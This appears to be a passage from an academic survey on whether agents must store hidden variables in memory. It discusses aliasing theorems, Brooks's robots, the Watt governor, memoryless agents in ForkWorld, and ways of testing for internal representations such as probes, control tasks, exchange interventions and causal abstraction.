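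This agent stores the border colour as extra information, but a similar code works for the four beliefs alone. One unit records whether the three cues agreed, and the other holds the exclusive-or of that value and the majority side. The first unit carries no information about the hidden bit and the second carries only 0.034 bits, but together they carry all 0.594 bits. A recoding preserves the information in the whole memory and the best score an unrestricted reader could get from it, but it may change what any single unit carries and how easily a simple reader can extract the information.

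### Rereading instead of remembering

Many current systems don't have to compress their history into a memory. Transformers, the network design behind most large language models, process a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments or other symbols) and can access all the earlier ones at every step. A recurrent network has to pass everything it will need later through a state of fixed size. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer has no comparable incentive to compress.

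What the aliasing theorem implies depends on which part of the network counts as memory. If memory is the entire stored context, two different histories never share a memory state, so even an untrained transformer has an aliased mass of zero. If memory is the final layer's activity at the moment of choice, the theorem does constrain it, but that activity needs to contain only the chosen action.

In one version of the cue task, a transformer reads five tokens (three cues, a blank and the correct side) and learns to predict each token from those before it. After two left cues, the third is left with probability 0.765, so the final activity at the second cue has to reflect the evidence. After the third cue, however, the next token is always the blank, so the final activity there can be the same for all eight cue sequences. At the blank, the network attends to the cues, counts them and predicts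 the correct side with the right probability. It can therefore predict perfectly at every position even though its final activity at the third cue contains no information about the cues.

Teoh and colleagues cite a theorem from *The Belief State Transformer* (2024), which likewise shows that training a network only to predict the next token does not guarantee a sufficient summary of the past at each step. According to that paper, training a network to predict several tokens ahead doesn't produce a compact summary either.

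Teoh and colleagues therefore add a second training objective, in which a small auxiliary network has to predict the transformer's next final-layer activity from its present activity and the next token. In the five-token task, the activity at the blank must contain the odds on each side. The blank is uninformative, so the auxiliary network can predict that activity only if the activity after the third cue already contains the odds. Teoh and colleagues prove that if a network meets both objectives perfectly, its activity at each position is enough to predict the rest of the sequence. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses the same objective to add a pressure to compress that a language model otherwise lacks.

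Teoh and colleagues call the resulting activity a belief state, but their definition covers any function of the history that predicts the future as well as the whole history does, including a verbatim copy of the history. Their theorem guarantees that the necessary information is present at each step, but not that the network has discarded the rest. This guarantee comes from the added objective rather than from good predictions alone.

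### Which hidden variable?

Knowing exactly which histories an agent's memory separates might not settle which variable the memory represents. In a second version of the cue task, for example, there is no hidden bit while the agent watches the cues. The game picks the first cue at random, and the second repeats it with probability 0.68. If those two agree, the third matches them with probability 0.765. If they disagree, the third is equally likely to point either way. The game tosses a weighted coin to decide the winning side only after the agent has chosen. The coin lands left with probability 0.985, 0.8, 0.2 or 0.015 if the agent saw three, two, one or no left cues, respectively.

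Every combination of cues and winning side has the same probability in this game as in the original, so the same policies are optimal and get the same scores. An identical agent memory carries information about an existing bit in the original game, but a forecast of a future coin toss in this one. However long the agent played, neither it nor an observer who saw only the play could tell which game the agent was playing.

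The theory of hidden Markov models covers this situation more generally. A hidden Markov model is a POMDP without actions or rewards. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) defines two models as output equivalent if they give the same probability to every finite sequence of observations. Hayashi (2018), in *Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model*, studies models that have different matrices of transition probabilities but produce the same observed behaviour, and treats them as equivalent because observations cannot distinguish them. Examples are easy to construct, for instance by splitting the state "left" into two states that behave identically. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) points out that a model with more hidden states can always reproduce the observations of a smaller one.

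Under some conditions, the observations determine the hidden model. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) assumes that the process keeps moving among all its hidden states, that its transition matrix has full rank (no row is a weighted sum of the others), and that each hidden state gives a different distribution of observations. Among models that meet these conditions, the observations determine the number of states and all the probabilities, but not the names of the states. With two hidden states, the distribution of 11 successive observations is enough. The cue task does not meet these conditions, because its hidden bit never changes within an episode.

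Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents that make the same predictions must share a hidden variable. Each agent explains two observations with a hidden variable, and the observations are independent once that variable is known. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second agent's, whatever variable the second agent uses, if and only if each observation alone determines the first agent's variable. For example, two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium are independent given the temperature, and either part alone reveals the temperature.

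The hidden bit in the cue task explains the dependence between the cues, but a single cue leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about it, so the guarantee fails. The guarantee would nearly hold if the agent saw two batches of 25 cues. The majority of a batch is wrong in fewer than one episode in 2,500, so either batch leaves less than 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the bit. Wentworth and Lorell show that their theorem still holds approximately under small errors of this kind, so any variable that explained the dependence between the batches would almost determine the bit.

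Their theorem still does not determine the encoding. The second agent's variable could be a verbatim record of the first batch, because the batches are independent once one of them is known. One could then recover the bit from the agent's variable, even though the agent would not have computed it.

### What noise and small weights add

The scrambler at the start of this section could use any code, but a real network is limited to codes that its own layers can decode, and training may favour some of these over others. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much the code can still vary in a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network has two layers and no nonlinear steps. One weight matrix turns the input into hidden activity, and another turns that activity into the output.

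The output depends only on the product of the two matrices. If the first matrix stretches or mixes the hidden activity in any reversible way, the second can undo it. The hidden layer may also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the second matrix cancels them. Braun and colleagues show that networks with the lowest possible training error can have almost arbitrary hidden activity. For example, they chose weights that made the hidden activity for a set of items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

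They then asked which additional demands would narrow the choice. A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows the main idea. If it has to copy its input, its two weights a and b must satisfy ab = 1, so they could be 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1.

- If noise affects the input, both networks pass it on unchanged, so input noise gives no reason to prefer either.
- New test inputs give no reason either, since both networks produce the same output for every input.
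- If independent noise of variance s affects each weight and the input is 1, the squared output error is approximately (a² + b²)s. That is 2s for the balanced network and 100s for the other.

Robustness to noise in the weights therefore favours small, balanced weights. Since ab must equal 1, a² + b² is smallest when both weights are 1 or both are −1, so the hidden activity is fixed except for its sign. Braun and colleagues prove the corresponding result for larger networks. If a network is as robust as possible to noise in its weights, or if its weights are as small as possible overall, its hidden activity is fixed up to rotation and reflection. In both cases, the network drops the irrelevant parts of the input, and the task determines how similar the hidden activity is for any two inputs.

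Selecting for robustness to weight noise and selecting for small weights can still lead to different internal arrangements. In a task where networks had to place items in a hierarchy, hidden activity reflected only the hierarchy in the networks most robust to weight noise, but also reflected similarities among the inputs in those with the smallest weights. The two criteria coincide if the input features are uncorrelated and equally variable.

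Braun and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognize handwritten digits. They altered one network until its hidden activity for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing its classification of any training image. In other tests they rescaled units, duplicated them, or added units that did not affect the output. These networks computed the same function as before, but noise in the weights generally harmed them more than it harmed the originals.

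Weight noise and small weights could therefore provide some of the pressure against surplus that Nayebi's corollary requires. However, the exact results are for two-layer linear networks without memory, and they describe the best solutions without showing that training finds them. Braun and colleagues regard the preference for such solutions as an inductive bias of the system or its training, not a general principle. The preference also does not determine which units carry a variable, since a rotation can spread a variable from one unit across the whole layer.

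## The case that agents can do well without storing the hidden variable

The aliasing theorems imply that an agent's memory must carry information about the hidden variable, however the agent encodes that memory. Some roboticists and philosophers doubt that success requires this, arguing that an agent in constant contact with its surroundings can use them in place of an internal record.

### Robots without a map

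Brooks built mobile robots from layers of control, each of which connects sensors to motors on its own. In one robot from his 1991 paper, the lowest layer avoids obstacles, the second makes the robot wander, and the third looks for distant places and heads towards them. No layer keeps a map of the room for the others to use. If someone moves a chair, the robot senses it in its new position and has no outdated map to correct.

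Jordanous (2020), looking back on the paper, explains that Brooks wanted to remove both explicit representations and engineered environments from robotics. Brooks took the evolution of human intelligence as his guide and thought complex representations were holding back attempts to model the mind.

Brooks rejected a central model that the rest of the robot consults, but his robots did have internal state. Each layer is a network of simple machines, and each machine has a handful of states, one or two registers that hold numbers, and one or two timers. All of this counts as memory under the aliasing theorems. A robot that solved the cue task by keeping a running count in a register would therefore be consistent with both Brooks's view and the theorems.

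His evidence is also narrower than his thesis. Avoiding obstacles and wandering depend mostly on what the sensors detect at the moment, so few hidden variables matter in these tasks. The robots show that such behaviour needs no map, but we can't infer much from them about tasks like the cue task, where the evidence disappears before the agent has to act.

### The Watt governor

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a nearly steady speed while the steam pressure and workload vary. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, and a linkage from the arms to the throttle valve reduces the flow of steam. If the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens.

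In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one. The computational governor would measure the engine's speed, the steam pressure and the workload, store each as a symbol, calculate how far to turn the valve, turn it, and repeat. Watt's governor does the same job without these steps, and van Gelder concluded that it contains no representations. He accepted that the arm angle is correlated with the engine speed, but did not think this made the angle a representation, because the correlation is simple only once the engine has settled, and the angle and the speed continually influence each other.

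Van Gelder suggested that cognition might work more like the governor than a digital computer. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he developed this into the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, meaning systems whose quantities change over time according to rules that link them. He defended this claim as an open empirical hypothesis and an alternative to the view that cognition is computation.

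In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, a reply from the same year, Bechtel distinguishes a representation's role as a stand-in for something outside the system from its format. He argues that dynamical models may use an unfamiliar format but still need stand-ins. In the governor, the arm angle stands in for the speed of the flywheel. The valve cannot respond to that speed directly, so the engineer added the arms to put it into a form that can move the valve.

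Tonneau traces the dispute to different conceptions of representation, which would explain why the two sides can agree on every fact about the mechanism. But deciding whether the arm angle represents engine speed wouldn't settle whether the governor stores a hidden variable. The flywheel turns the spindle, so engine speed is the governor's current observation. The hidden variable is the workload, which the governor never measures.

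Suppose a governor holds a steam engine's valve half open at 100 revolutions per minute and opens it another ten percentage points for each revolution per minute the engine loses. If the steam pressure is constant and extra machinery raises the valve opening the engine needs from 50 to 70 per cent, the engine slows to 98 revolutions per minute and settles there. The governor limits the speed error to 2 per cent without any record of past workloads.

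Once the engine has settled, each workload has its own arm angle, so an observer who knew the steam pressure could work out the workload from the angle. When the extra machinery stops, the engine returns to 100 revolutions per minute, and the arm angle no longer gives any information about the earlier load. Holding exactly 100 under every workload would require something more, such as the integrator in the cruise-control example.

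### When a task does not force storage

The governor can work without storing the hidden variable because its errors show up quickly and it can correct them. There are several other reasons a task may not require storage.

One action may be good enough whatever the hidden variable is. If the cue task offers a certain reward of 0.9, an agent that has forgotten every cue can take that reward each time and score only 0.044 less than an agent with the full belief. Yamin and colleagues include this exception in their definitions. They count two domains as equivalent for control if the same actions are near-optimal in both for every goal and state, however much their dynamics differ.

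An agent doesn't need to store the variable if its current observation reveals the variable or all the evidence about it. If the three cues stay on the screen until the choice, the agent can count them and score 0.896 without remembering anything, though it still has to infer which side is more likely. Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model applies here, as long as the agent can look again when it needs to.

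Feedback can reduce the effect of an initial mistake. Suppose that in the cue task, the screen tells the agent when its first choice is wrong and lets it choose again for a penalty of 0.01. An agent that always tries left first, and goes right if it sees the error message, averages 0.995 without using the cues. An agent that starts with the majority side averages 0.999. The cues carry as much information about the bit as before, but using them now raises the average by only 0.004.

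Choosing actions at random can sometimes make up for not knowing the current state. It can help when the agent gets the same observation several times and needs to act differently on different occasions. If the agent makes only one choice, randomness cannot raise the best average score it could get without knowing the hidden variable.

Cifuentes illustrates this with an environment that has three states and two actions. The agent starts in the first state, and its goal is to reach the third. It has to use one action in the first state and the other in the second, but the two states look identical. A deterministic memoryless agent always uses the same action in both, so it never reaches the goal. A memoryless agent that picks between the actions at random reaches it with probability one. If a wrong action leaves the agent where it is, this takes four steps on average, whereas an agent that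 remembers whether it has already moved needs only two.

Cifuentes compares this with testing whether a number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test uses random choices and well-known facts about modular arithmetic, while the AKS algorithm avoids randomness by relying on deeper mathematics. The comparison is limited because, in his theorem, an agent that moves at random still needs the transition probabilities to choose between goals.

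Finally, an agent can use the environment to record the cues. Suppose the agent in the cue task stands on a line and can see its own position. It takes one step towards the side that each cue indicates, and when the screen goes blank, it chooses the side on which it is standing. This rule uses only the current cue and position, yet it scores 0.896. The agent ends up one or three steps to the left or right of the centre, and this displacement equals the lead in cues for one side over the other. Its position therefore determines the full belief and carries 0.594 bits about the hidden bit, while its internal memory carries none.

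### A memoryless agent in ForkWorld

An agent can combine several of these ways to avoid storing the hidden variable. In ForkWorld, where the up and down buttons trade places in half of all episodes, Yamin and colleagues say that a memoryless agent can succeed at most 50 per cent of the time. That limit holds for memoryless agents that never randomize or that commit to an arm, but a calculation not in their paper shows that it does not hold for all memoryless agents.

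One version of the grid has arms two cells long instead of three, no time limit, and the upper end as the goal. Reaching either end finishes the episode. The agent presses up with probability 0.1 at the fork, 0.1 in the cell above it and 0.999 in the cell below it. Otherwise it presses down. These probabilities never change, and the agent remembers nothing.

After leaving the fork, the agent either reaches an end or returns to the fork, and both take exactly two steps. The probabilities for one such excursion are as follows.

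| Result of one excursion | Normal domain | Swapped domain |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Reaches the wrong end | 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 | 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999 |
| Returns to the fork | 0.9891 | 0.0901 |

Each return puts the agent back where it started, so its overall chance of success is the probability of reaching the goal divided by the probability of reaching either end. This is 0.01 ÷ 0.0109 = 0.92 in the normal domain and 0.81 ÷ 0.9099 = 0.89 in the swapped domain.

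The agent succeeds because its position is correlated with the domain. At the fork it usually presses down, which moves it down in the normal domain and up in the swapped one. If it is then below the fork, the domain is probably normal, and pressing up is the safe response. If it is above the fork, the domain is probably swapped, and pressing down again will take it to the goal. After the first press, its position carries 0.53 bits of information about the domain.

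Returning to the fork erases this record. In the normal domain, the agent therefore keeps moving between the fork and the cell below until it happens to press up twice in a row, once at the fork and once above it. This takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.0109, or about 92, excursions, which is about 183 steps. In the swapped domain, it needs only 2.2 steps.

A more patient agent can bring its success rate as close to 1 as desired. With probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.999999, the agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time in both domains, but it takes almost 20,000 steps on average in the normal domain. So if delay isn't penalized, no success rate below 100 per cent proves that an agent in this grid has memory.

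ForkWorld gives a penalty of 0.01 per step, so 183 steps add up to a penalty of 1.83, more than the reward of 1. From the fork onward, the first agent averages −0.92 in the normal domain and 0.87 in the swapped one, or about −0.02 overall. An agent that simply commits to one arm takes two steps, succeeds half the time, and averages 0.48.

A less patient memoryless agent, which presses up with probability 0.2 at the fork, 0.5 above it and 1 below it, does better than both. It always succeeds in the normal domain, taking 20 steps on average, and succeeds two thirds of the time in the swapped domain, taking 3.3 steps. After step penalties it averages 0.72, and no other memoryless agent does noticeably better. An agent with memory averages 0.97 because it can try one button, see which way it moves, and then go straight to the goal.

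The gap between the best agents with and without memory depends on the cost of a step.

| Cost per step | Commits to one arm | Best without memory | Best with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | approaches 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.85 |

At a step cost of 0.01, an agent without memory can average at most 0.72, so only a higher average score proves that an agent uses memory. At a step cost of 0.05, randomizing gains almost nothing over committing to one arm.

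Time limits and discounting have similar effects. The 50-step limit from Yamin and colleagues' runs leaves the agent time for 23 excursions after crossing the corridor. This lowers the first agent's success rate in the normal domain from 0.92 to 0.20. The less patient agent still succeeds at a rate of 0.91 in normal episodes and 0.67 in swapped ones, an average of 0.79. Under their discount factor of 0.99, a success loses 1 per cent of its value for every step of delay. Even without step costs, this would reduce the value of the first agent's result in the normal domain from 0.92 to 0.32.

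The memoryless network in the experiment cannot randomize after training, so 50 per cent is still the right ceiling for it. But the calculation affects what one can infer about an agent of unknown design. A success rate of 0.79 would be strong evidence of memory if the alternative were a fixed choice of arm, but in the two-cell version it would be no evidence of memory if the agent might be randomizing.

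### What the escapes leave standing

A defender of the theorems can reply that each example of an agent doing well without storing the hidden variable violates one of the theorems' stated conditions. The theorem from Yamin and colleagues does not apply if one action is good enough in both domains, or if the observation at the bottleneck reveals the domain.

The theorem requires that a bad action at the bottleneck lose a minimum amount of value, so agents that succeed through feedback or patient randomizing do not contradict it. If there is no penalty for delay, an agent that knows the domain can press the wrong button at the fork, come back, and still be certain of the reward. The mistake then loses no value, and the theorem does not apply. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the wrong button adds two steps and loses 0.02, so the theorem applies to any agent whose regret is low enough. The best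 memoryless agent's regret is far too high, since it averages 0.72 while an agent told the domain averages 0.98.

Nayebi's theorem rules out the same ways of doing well without storing the hidden variable, but it does so differently. It compares histories that end with the same observation, so the agent cannot tell them apart by its position on a line or by cues still on the screen. It scores each bet separately, so the agent cannot make up for aliasing with a later correction or a random choice.

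The reply is a sound defense of the theorems, but it doesn't show that everyday tasks meet their conditions. People and robots can often look again, leave things where they will find them, or easily correct a mistake. An evaluator has to check whether a given task rules out these options before inferring from a score that the agent stores the hidden variable internally.

Defenders can also point out that the agent's position can carry the information. It does in the version of the cue task with the line, and in ForkWorld it carries some of the information until the agent returns to the fork. The bounds on information still hold for the agent and its surroundings taken together.

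Even when the expanded system stores the cues, someone who examines only the network's internal activity would find no record of them, or would find one only because the network is currently seeing its position. An experimenter can distinguish storage in the agent's position from storage in the network by moving the agent back to the centre of the line just before the screen goes blank. An agent that relied on its position would then score 0.5, while one that counted the cues internally can still score 0.896.

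## When stored information counts as a representation, and how to test for it

An agent that still scores 0.896 after an experimenter moves it back to the centre of the line must store something about the cues in its network. People who disagree about whether that stored state is a representation of the hidden bit often use the word "representation" differently. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that machine-learning researchers commonly call any internal activity of a network a representation. In that sense every network has representations, so an argument that agents must have them would be trivial. Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for states that help explain why a system succeeds or fails.

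In an example invented by Harding, the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. Checking this suggestion requires first deciding what inside BERT would count as treating a word as a verb.

### Four criteria

Harding divides a system into an upstream part, which turns the input into internal activity, and a downstream part, which turns that activity into output. She proposes that the activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the activity could misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition. The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes a family of theories that are similar at their core. In these theories,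 internal states have relations to the world that the system can exploit, such as correlation, and the states interact in processes that serve some task.

For learned agents, it helps to also require that the information be accessible, meaning that a reader of limited power can extract it. That makes four criteria, and a score of 0.896 in the cue task supports some of them much more strongly than others.

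| Criterion | Test | What the score establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The state carries information about the bit | Estimate how well the best possible reader could predict the bit | The memory carries at least 0.518 bits |
| A limited reader can extract it | Fit a probe of stated complexity, with controls | The agent's own action rule can extract it |
| The agent's choice depends on it | Exchange the state between episodes | The choice depends on the memory as a whole |
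| It can be wrong and then misleads the agent | Correct or falsify the state and watch the choice | The agent errs in 10.4 per cent of episodes |

The theorems guarantee only that the agent's action rule can extract the information from memory, and that rule may be so complex that no simple probe could extract it too. The guarantee about use is also limited. Memory is by definition everything through which the history affects the next action, so the action must depend on it, but the score doesn't show which unit or group of units the action depends on.

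Error is the hardest criterion to apply. In 10.4 per cent of episodes, most of the cues are wrong. When the bit is left in such an episode, the majority agent reaches the blank screen in the state that usually accompanies right, and it goes right. Harding counts a state as incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks, so this state seems to misrepresent the bit, although it records the cues accurately. Harding notes that some philosophers would deny that this is misrepresentation, because the agent worked properly and the fault lay only in its surroundings. If a faulty counter had produced the state for "right" after the cues left, left, right, the state would be wrong about the cues as well. The score doesn't determine whether the state is about the bit or about the cues.

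Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, raise a related difficulty. If a network that judges whether two shapes are the same gets one pair wrong, we can say that it checks for sameness and made a mistake, or that it correctly computes a slightly different relation. The second description fits the behaviour better but rules out misrepresentation. We need some further reason to prefer the first, such as its simplicity or the fact that a larger system treats the answer as an error and corrects it.

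Some philosophers would drop the criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a mostly inaccurate representation can support robust success within a particular domain, so inaccuracy need not lead to failure. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general and so less useful in explanations.

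### Beliefs that an observer attributes

The good regulator theorem of Virgo and colleagues lets an observer attribute beliefs to any deterministic agent that can keep itself and its environment in acceptable states. An agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state that the system never leaves once it is inside. The observer picks such a set and says that an agent in a given internal state believes the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set.

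These beliefs update consistently. If the agent considers an environment state possible, it will also consider whatever state comes next possible, because the system never leaves the set and the next environment state must therefore be paired in the set with the agent's next internal state. The agent may forget some of what it could have inferred, but it never rules out the true environment state. Virgo and colleagues also prove the converse, that an agent with consistent beliefs of this kind is a good regulator if, by those beliefs, it always meets its goals.

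Applying the definitions to the cue task shows how much the observer contributes. The theorem has no probabilities, so let the environment's state specify, before the episode starts, which cues will be wrong. A situation is acceptable if the agent has not chosen the wrong side. Suppose the majority agent has just seen one left cue.

- If the observer picks every situation that arises in episodes with at least two correct cues, the agent believes that the bit could be either left or right, because the next two cues might both point right.
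- If the observer picks only the situations that arise when all three cues are correct, the agent is certain that the bit is left.

Both sets satisfy the theorem, and the agent's internal state is the same in both. Even an agent that goes left in every episode is a good regulator by this definition, because it always succeeds when the bit is left. The observer can say that the agent has a fixed belief that the bit is left.

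Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial. They give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so can be assigned only one, unchanging belief about the door. A detective is at the other extreme, because the beliefs attributed to them change as they use clues to eliminate suspects. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that engineers should always begin by building a model. They also deny that interpretations are arbitrary, because interpretations depend on real patterns in a system's behaviour.

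The statistical theorems can exclude some trivial descriptions. Over many episodes, an observer can count how often the bit is "left" when the agent is in each memory state. For an agent that scores 0.896, these frequencies must differ between memory states, and once the task is fixed, they don't depend on the observer's choice of a set. But calling the frequencies the agent's beliefs is an interpretation that goes beyond the counts.

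### Why a successful probe may show little

A probe may succeed in reading a variable from a network's internal activity because the network computed the variable or because the probe did. All the agent's information about the bit comes from the cues. If its memory stores the cues verbatim, a probe that can count them will predict the bit in 89.6 per cent of episodes, whether or not the agent ever counts them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, reject an earlier comparison of probes to thermometers and instead compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

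One response is to measure only the information that a specified kind of reader can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) gives the example of intercepted military messages. The encrypted text has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it doesn't help a reader who can't decrypt it. Usable information is how much the best predictor in a chosen family reduces uncertainty about the variable when given the state. If the family includes every possible predictor, this equals mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure observer-relative because it depends on who is reading.

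A logistic probe, which converts a weighted sum of unit values into a probability, can use none of the 0.518 bits in the exclusive-or memory, so its best prediction is always 0.5.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network processes its input. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. A probe can therefore provide evidence that a network has done part of the inference, if one can rule out that the probe did it.

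### Controls for probes

The simplest control is to give the same probe the raw history. In the cue task, a linear probe on the three cues already scores 0.896, because the majority is a weighted sum compared with a threshold. The same score on the agent's memory would show that the agent had stored the cues, but not that it had combined them.

The variant in which half the episodes have misleading cues is a better test, because the agent has to combine the practice rounds with the later cues. No single input is related to the hidden bit, so a logistic probe on the raw history can't predict the bit better than chance. If the same probe succeeds on the memory, something before the probe has combined the inputs.

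A probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing. An untrained network also mixes its inputs through random weights and nonlinear steps, and with enough units, some of these random combinations may happen to be useful to the probe. Researchers should therefore fit the same probe to an untrained network of the same design as a baseline. Only the improvement over that baseline can be due to training.

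Another control gives the probe labels that are unrelated to the task. Hewitt and Liang assign a random label to each type of input and keep it fixed. In their tests on language, each word has the same randomly chosen part of speech in every sentence. If every episode got a new random label instead, no probe could predict the labels of new episodes, and the control would reveal little about the probe's power. They argue that only the probe can learn the fixed assignment, since the network had no reason to encode it. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy.

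The equivalent in the cue task is to assign a random label to each of the eight cue sequences. Of the 256 ways to assign two labels, a linear probe on the cues can reproduce 104 perfectly. Even a simple probe can therefore fit many arbitrary labelings when there are few distinct histories. For the same reason, the linear probes in ForkWorld would probably have fitted random labels almost as well as the real ones.

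Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines, but object that giving each word a random label makes the task artificial. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but the control gives it the same label every time, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that got 74.5 per cent on such a control, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the network's own activity cannot help a probe succeed on a control with random labels.

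Other researchers limit or measure the probe's complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the network's activity. A probe that reaches high accuracy only through a complicated rule, or after many examples, therefore scores worse.

A test can also subtract the information a probe could get from another variable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information for this purpose. In ForkWorld, conditioning on the visible goal would have removed any part of the probe's success that came from the goal.

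### Exchanging states between episodes

Even a well-controlled probe can't show that the agent uses the information the probe finds. Testing that requires changing the agent's internal state and observing the effect. In an exchange intervention, also called an interchange intervention or activation patching, the experimenter runs two episodes, copies an internal state from one (the donor) into the other (the recipient), and lets the recipient continue.

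Suppose the experimenter swaps the agent's whole memory between two episodes with opposite bits while the screen is blank. The agent then chooses the side that matches the donor episode's bit 89.6 per cent of the time. That side is wrong in the recipient episode, so accuracy falls from 89.6 to 10.4 per cent. Swapping memories between episodes with the same bit leaves accuracy at 89.6 per cent.

These figures follow from the score alone if the history affects the choice only through the exchanged state. Exchanging the whole memory therefore tests whether the experimenter has found all of it, but not how the agent encodes it. If the agent relied on its position on the line, for example, exchanging only its network activity would leave accuracy at 0.896.

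The more informative experiments exchange part of the network, and their results are often intermediate. If the choice follows the donor in a fraction f of opposite-bit exchanges and the recipient's own cues in the rest, accuracy is 0.896 − 0.792f. An accuracy of 0.7 would then mean that the choice follows the donor about a quarter of the time, probably because the rest of the network holds another copy of the information or because the agent combines several partial records.

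An accuracy of 0.5 fits this account with f equal to one half, but it also fits an agent that is guessing because of the exchange. Exchanges between a donor and a recipient with the same bit can separate the two explanations. If the choice sometimes follows the donor and sometimes the recipient, accuracy in these exchanges stays at 0.896. If it falls to 0.5, the exchange has disrupted the memory without transferring the donor's bit. Exchanging only one unit of the exclusive-or code has this effect, because the agent uses that unit but the unit doesn't carry the bit by itself.

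Harding proposes similar interventions, using "ablate" to test whether a system uses stored information, and "modify" and "correct" to test for misrepresentation. In cue-task episodes where most cues were wrong, a correction would replace the agent's memory with a state that normally leads to the true side. If the original memory causes the agent's mistakes, accuracy should rise from 0.896 to 1. Always inserting the state for the false side should reduce accuracy to 0.

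### Any algorithm in any network

Exchange interventions are the basis of causal abstraction, a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for research on how networks work internally. The experimenter writes down an algorithm with internal variables and looks for a mapping from network activity to those variables. The network implements the algorithm if exchanging the activity mapped to a variable always changes the output in the same way as exchanging that variable in the algorithm.

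A method called distributed alignment search trains the mapping. Researchers usually restrict it to rotations, on the assumption that networks store variables along straight directions in their activity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it, given five assumptions:

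- the possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are;
- no layer gives two different inputs the same activity;
- at every layer, some activity leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough room, in the right order of layers, for the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

In the cue task, suppose a network's activity preserves the three cues exactly, and an experimenter claims that the network computes some intermediate variable before choosing. A mapping can decode the cues, compute the variable itself and present it as a separate coordinate. When the experimenter swaps in another value for that coordinate, the mapping has to convert the new combination of coordinates back into network activity. The eight cue sequences occupy only eight points in the space of possible activity, so the mapping can send the new combination to any unused point from which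 the network makes the required choice. The mapping therefore performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items were of the same kind, either both matched or both mismatched. Rotations gave much poorer results in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, as previous work had found. With flexible mappings, the difference between layers disappeared. The most flexible mappings also achieved over 80 per cent accuracy on exchanges in networks with random weights.

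They repeated the test with Pythia, a family of language models. The models had to complete sentences about who receives an object. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. A flexible mapping fitted this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, and less accurately to small trained models that never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network succeeds at the task. Passing the exchange test with an unrestricted mapping therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

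The dilemma in the paper's title is how far to restrict the mappings. Allowing only linear mappings may miss variables that a network stores in some other form, but with no restriction the test excludes almost nothing. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings where there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise some trade-off between the mapping's accuracy and its complexity. They point out that researchers debating probes faced the same trade-off and never resolved it.

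### Replies to the dilemma

The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In one test, Sutter and colleagues trained mappings on sentences that used one set of names. The mappings worked on new sentences with those names but failed on sentences with different names. They regard the mappings in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, which suggests that experimenters should always test a mapping on inputs unlike those used to find it.

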